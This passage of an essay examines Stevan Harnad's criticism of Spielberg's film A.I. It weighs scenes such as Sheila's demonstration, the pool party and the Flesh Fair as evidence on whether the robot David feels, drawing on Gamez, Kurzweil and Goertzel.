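Harnad thinks Spielberg wasted the chance to make a film about these questions and relied on stereotypes about robots instead. His example is the forest scene where mutilated robots that still work search a heap of dismembered ones for replacement parts. Metal shows through their broken skin. Without the visible metal, Harnad says, they could be people looking for organ transplants. The metal suggests that they differ from people in some important way, but viewers never learn how. If the robots really feel, he thinks the scene is only about cruelty towards "feeling people with metal organs", which he calls trivial and banal.

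This seems right about the forest, but Harnad doesn't mention an earlier scene in which Spielberg shows David's insides to better effect. David has damaged himself by eating spinach, and Monica holds his hand while engineers slide circuit boards out of his chest. He cheerfully tells her not to worry, because it doesn't hurt. In *Human, mecha, supermecha and David*, published in Bright Lights Film Journal, a philosopher who admires the film points out how much this unsettles her. She has been comforting a child who says he isn't suffering, and she has to wonder whether a machine has fooled her. Then she goes back to his side. For a moment Monica has the doubt Harnad wanted the whole audience to have, and it comes from what David said, even though the metal was in plain view.

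Harnad's second target is the Blue Fairy. He says we know that by "real" Pinocchio meant flesh instead of wood, and he suspects that *A.I.* is the same story with metal in place of wood. He is partly right, since David does think a change of substance will solve his problem. But David wants to be real so that Monica will love him. He has watched her love Martin, who is flesh, and reasonably concludes that she would love him too if he were flesh. Harnad's summary doesn't fit the original Pinocchio very well either. As Gamez describes Carlo Collodi's book, Pinocchio is a selfish boy who cares little about becoming real, and the fairy transforms him only after he has learned to work hard and be tender to his father.

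The philosopher in Bright Lights Film Journal goes further and argues that "real" in the film means loved. On this view, nobody can love until somebody has loved them, so David needs Monica's love to make his own genuine. The philosopher cites David's plea in the forest, quoted as "If you love me, I'll be so real for you." Gamez quotes the line with "let me" instead of "love me", and on that wording David is only begging for a chance. The philosopher also admits that the evidence for the "loved" reading is indirect. Still, David is seeking more than a body of flesh, and Harnad treated his quest too hastily.

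Harnad was also too quick to hold the borrowings from older films against Spielberg. He lists a few and infers that there was nothing more to the film. Other critics noticed at least as many and didn't draw that conclusion. The same essay cites Jonathan Rosenbaum of the *Chicago Reader*, who saw *A.I.* as a sequel to three of Kubrick's films and two of Spielberg's. Yet in *The Best of Both Worlds*, Rosenbaum called it the most philosophical film in Kubrick's canon and "the most intelligent in Spielberg's". A film can borrow heavily and still have an idea of its own, so Harnad's complaint depends on whether *A.I.* has one.

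### The premise that David feels

Harnad believes that viewers have to accept David's feelings because the film is fiction and its maker says he has them. The film's publicity supports this reading. Amblin's *His Love Is Real, But He Is Not*, the production company's page on the film, describes David as the first robot programmed to love, in a world where owners believe robots "are not supposed to have feelings". Many viewers have also taken David to have feelings. Bangor University's *AI at 25* (2026), an anniversary essay, contrasts him with today's chatbots because he "is imagined as a conscious being capable of suffering".

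Within the story, though, the main authority for David's love is Professor Hobby, who led the team that built him. Hobby's word is weak evidence, because his company has boxes of Davids ready to ship. Gamez thinks the film gives no reason to believe that David is conscious, although it strongly encourages viewers to infer it from how he behaves. The only significant mention of consciousness he finds is Hobby's promise of "an inner world of metaphor, of intuition", and of dreams, but Hobby does not say that David will see colours or smell coffee. Yet the plot depends on David being conscious. If David feels nothing, Gamez says, his pleading in the forest is no different from the notes of a mechanical flute player.

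Harnad probably understands Spielberg's intention better than Gamez does. Hobby wants to build a new kind of robot, and his proposal would be pointless if David's love were only a more elaborate performance. But Gamez is right that nobody in the film establishes that Hobby succeeded. Spielberg could have explored in depth the difference between what Hobby promised and what anyone could confirm, which would have brought the film close to the one Harnad wanted.

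Some viewers reject the premise in part. The reviewer in Christianity Today's *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence Directed by Steven Spielberg* says David's love isn't quite real, because love involves sacrifice and David isn't free. The philosopher in Bright Lights Film Journal suspects that David's two thousand years of begging a statue show fixation rather than love. Neither argument affects what Harnad says about cruelty, because he only needs David to feel something, and a boy with a hopeless fixation can suffer as much as a boy in love, perhaps more.

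A viewer may also reject the premise and hold that David, being a machine, merely runs a program that makes him seem to love. That view is hard to reconcile with what Hobby sets out to build, but it is still easy to hold, which supports Harnad's criticism. Someone can watch the whole film and leave as sure as before that programs can't feel, without having had to say why. If the film had raised Harnad's questions about hearts and DNA, that person would at least have had to look for a reason.

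### Sheila and the Flesh Fair

The best evidence against Harnad comes in the first scene. Hobby introduces his colleagues to Sheila, a current model who looks like a woman, and stabs her in the hand. When he asks what he did to her feelings, she answers that he did it to her hand. Asked about love, she says she would widen her eyes a little, breathe faster and warm her skin. When told to undress, she begins without embarrassment, and Hobby opens her face to remove her artificial brain. He then proposes to build a robot child that will "genuinely love" its parents. One of his team asks what responsibility a person would have towards a robot that genuinely loved them.

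Spielberg starts with the distinction between doing and feeling, and Sheila's definition of love could serve as a textbook example of it. A researcher in the film also raises the moral question conditionally, as Harnad does, by asking what we owe the robot if it feels. Harnad's claim that the film "misses completely" what follows from David's capacity to feel is unfair, because a character asks about it within the first few minutes.

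But Sheila makes the other-minds problem look easier than it is. She doesn't flinch or cry out, and she says that her feelings aren't involved. Hobby can tell that she feels no pain because she doesn't act as if she did. Harnad's problem would arise if she screamed, snatched her hand away and begged Hobby to stop. Hobby would then have to explain how he knew that she felt nothing, or how he would know that David felt something. None of his colleagues asks him this, and the researcher who asks about responsibility takes the answer for granted.

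Martin's friends come closer to a test at the pool party. They have heard that mechas have a "damage avoidance system", and they threaten David with a knife to see whether it works. He grabs Martin and begs for help. The damage avoidance system would explain this behaviour, while most viewers would say that David is frightened. Both descriptions fit everything that happens in the scene. Spielberg raises Harnad's problem of whether David feels anything, but the film moves on when Martin nearly drowns and the adults discuss whether David is dangerous.

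Mind Matters (2026), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, points out that a father at the Flesh Fair shows the owners have a procedure to make sure nobody mistakes a human for a robot. The procedure can establish what David is made of, but the crowd is left to judge whether he feels. The showman, Lord Johnson-Johnson, warns them not to be fooled by a clever simulation and promises that at the first strike they will see "the big lie come apart". He assumes that nobody will believe in David's feelings once his insides are on view. Harnad accuses the film of exploiting this stereotype, but Spielberg gives it to a villain, whom the crowd then pelts with the beanbags meant to tip acid over David.

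The crowd's reasons are no better than the showman's. According to Gamez, they spare David because he is so lifelike and looks so young. They had come to watch other mechas die, including one who asked for his pain receivers to be shut off, which should have troubled anyone listening. Unlike a child's face, pleading is at least some evidence of fear, yet a middle-aged robot with half his face missing might have pleaded just as hard and died. Harnad's "cuddly" fits this scene better than any other. Spielberg may have meant to criticize the crowd, but he relies on the same response from his own audience, who watch a child actor for most of the film.

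The mecha who asks for relief from pain is also a puzzle, because Sheila's generation isn't supposed to feel pain. Gamez attributes this to inconsistency, since viewers would hardly sympathize with robots who accepted destruction calmly. The philosopher in Bright Lights Film Journal thinks it may be deliberate. A faint tear runs down Sheila's face as Hobby opens it, and Teddy, an old toy, shows concern for Monica and both boys. Perhaps robots were developing an inner life that their designers hadn't planned and didn't notice. If so, Hobby was wrong about Sheila, and the opening scene shows a test of other minds that fails, though everyone in the room thinks it succeeds. The essay presents this as an unsettling possibility that the film doesn't confirm.

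Two AI researchers who reviewed the film before Harnad came to opposite conclusions about these older robots. Kurzweil (2001), in *Spielberg catches Kubrick's baton*, thought even the first generation was human enough to fear capture and to protect one another. He described David as more advanced because he can learn to love. He also praised the Flesh Fair for making cruelty to machines a serious issue; his lecture audiences usually laughed when he told them that nobody yet worried about causing pain to computer programs. Goertzel, in *AI, Hollywood Style*, also thought that David has feelings, and that he is the first robot in the world to have them. But he thought the others ran away only because they were programmed to, and didn't care whether they were caught.

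Goertzel doubted that anyone could easily build a machine that talks, acts and perceives as well as the film's robots without giving it feelings of some kind, because in people these abilities are closely connected with feelings. Watching the mechas flee, he wondered whether a survival instinct without feelings makes sense. After the Flesh Fair scene, he asked how we could tell "if a being is truly unfeeling" or just has feelings we can't understand.

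That is nearly the question Harnad said the film should have been about, and it occurred to Goertzel during a scene Harnad dismissed as a "sadistic rodeo". Goertzel had devoted his career to building thinking machines, so he may have had the question in mind before he saw the film. Even so, he and Kurzweil saw the same behaviour and disagreed about what lay behind it, which is the kind of uncertainty Harnad wanted from the film. Spielberg created it, perhaps by accident, with the minor robots, but he mostly settled the question in David's case.

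Kurzweil's review also shows how easily an expert could watch the film without noticing the problem. He writes that we will accept machines as human once they can understand and express our subtlest emotions. Expressing an emotion is a behavior, and Sheila could presumably have learned to do it better. Kurzweil moves from expressing feelings to having them without remarking on the step, and nothing in the film led him to question it.

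### Robots on screen

Harnad had written about film robots before he reviewed *A.I.* Turing had hidden the candidates in his test so that nobody would judge them by their looks. In 1991 Harnad argued that this precaution had become less necessary, because audiences who had grown fond of the robots in *Star Wars* would no longer hold a metal exterior against a robot that was convincing in every other way. He repeated the idea more tentatively in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, where he wrote that lifelike robots in films "may outstrip our prejudices". That would make it easier to judge a robot fairly in a test that includes its body.

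This sits awkwardly with the review. If *Star Wars* cured audiences of their prejudice against metal, it is odd that a glimpse of metal in a forest should still confuse them. Harnad could answer that being fond of a robot is different from believing that it feels. Children are fond of teddy bears. A film can make viewers like a machine without ever making them ask whether it has an inner life, and the liking may even make the question seem unnecessary. His title makes roughly that complaint about *A.I.*

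Harnad also thought films give a false idea of what engineers have built, because screen robots were so far ahead of real ones. In his July 2001 email to the reporter, he declined to give dates but doubted that real machines would catch up with science-fiction robots within a decade. He expected "stunning 'tricks'" that would not work much like a mind, but no fundamental breakthroughs.

He was right about the decade, since nobody had built anything like David by 2011. When Gamez later surveyed humanoid robots for his chapter, the ones with the most convincing faces moved badly, and their expressions still fell far short of Sheila's. Kurzweil, who called the film's androids "well-grounded science futurism", had made a bolder prediction that scientists would finish scanning and reverse-engineering the human brain within thirty years, by 2031. By the time of Gamez's survey, they had mapped one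 cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain.
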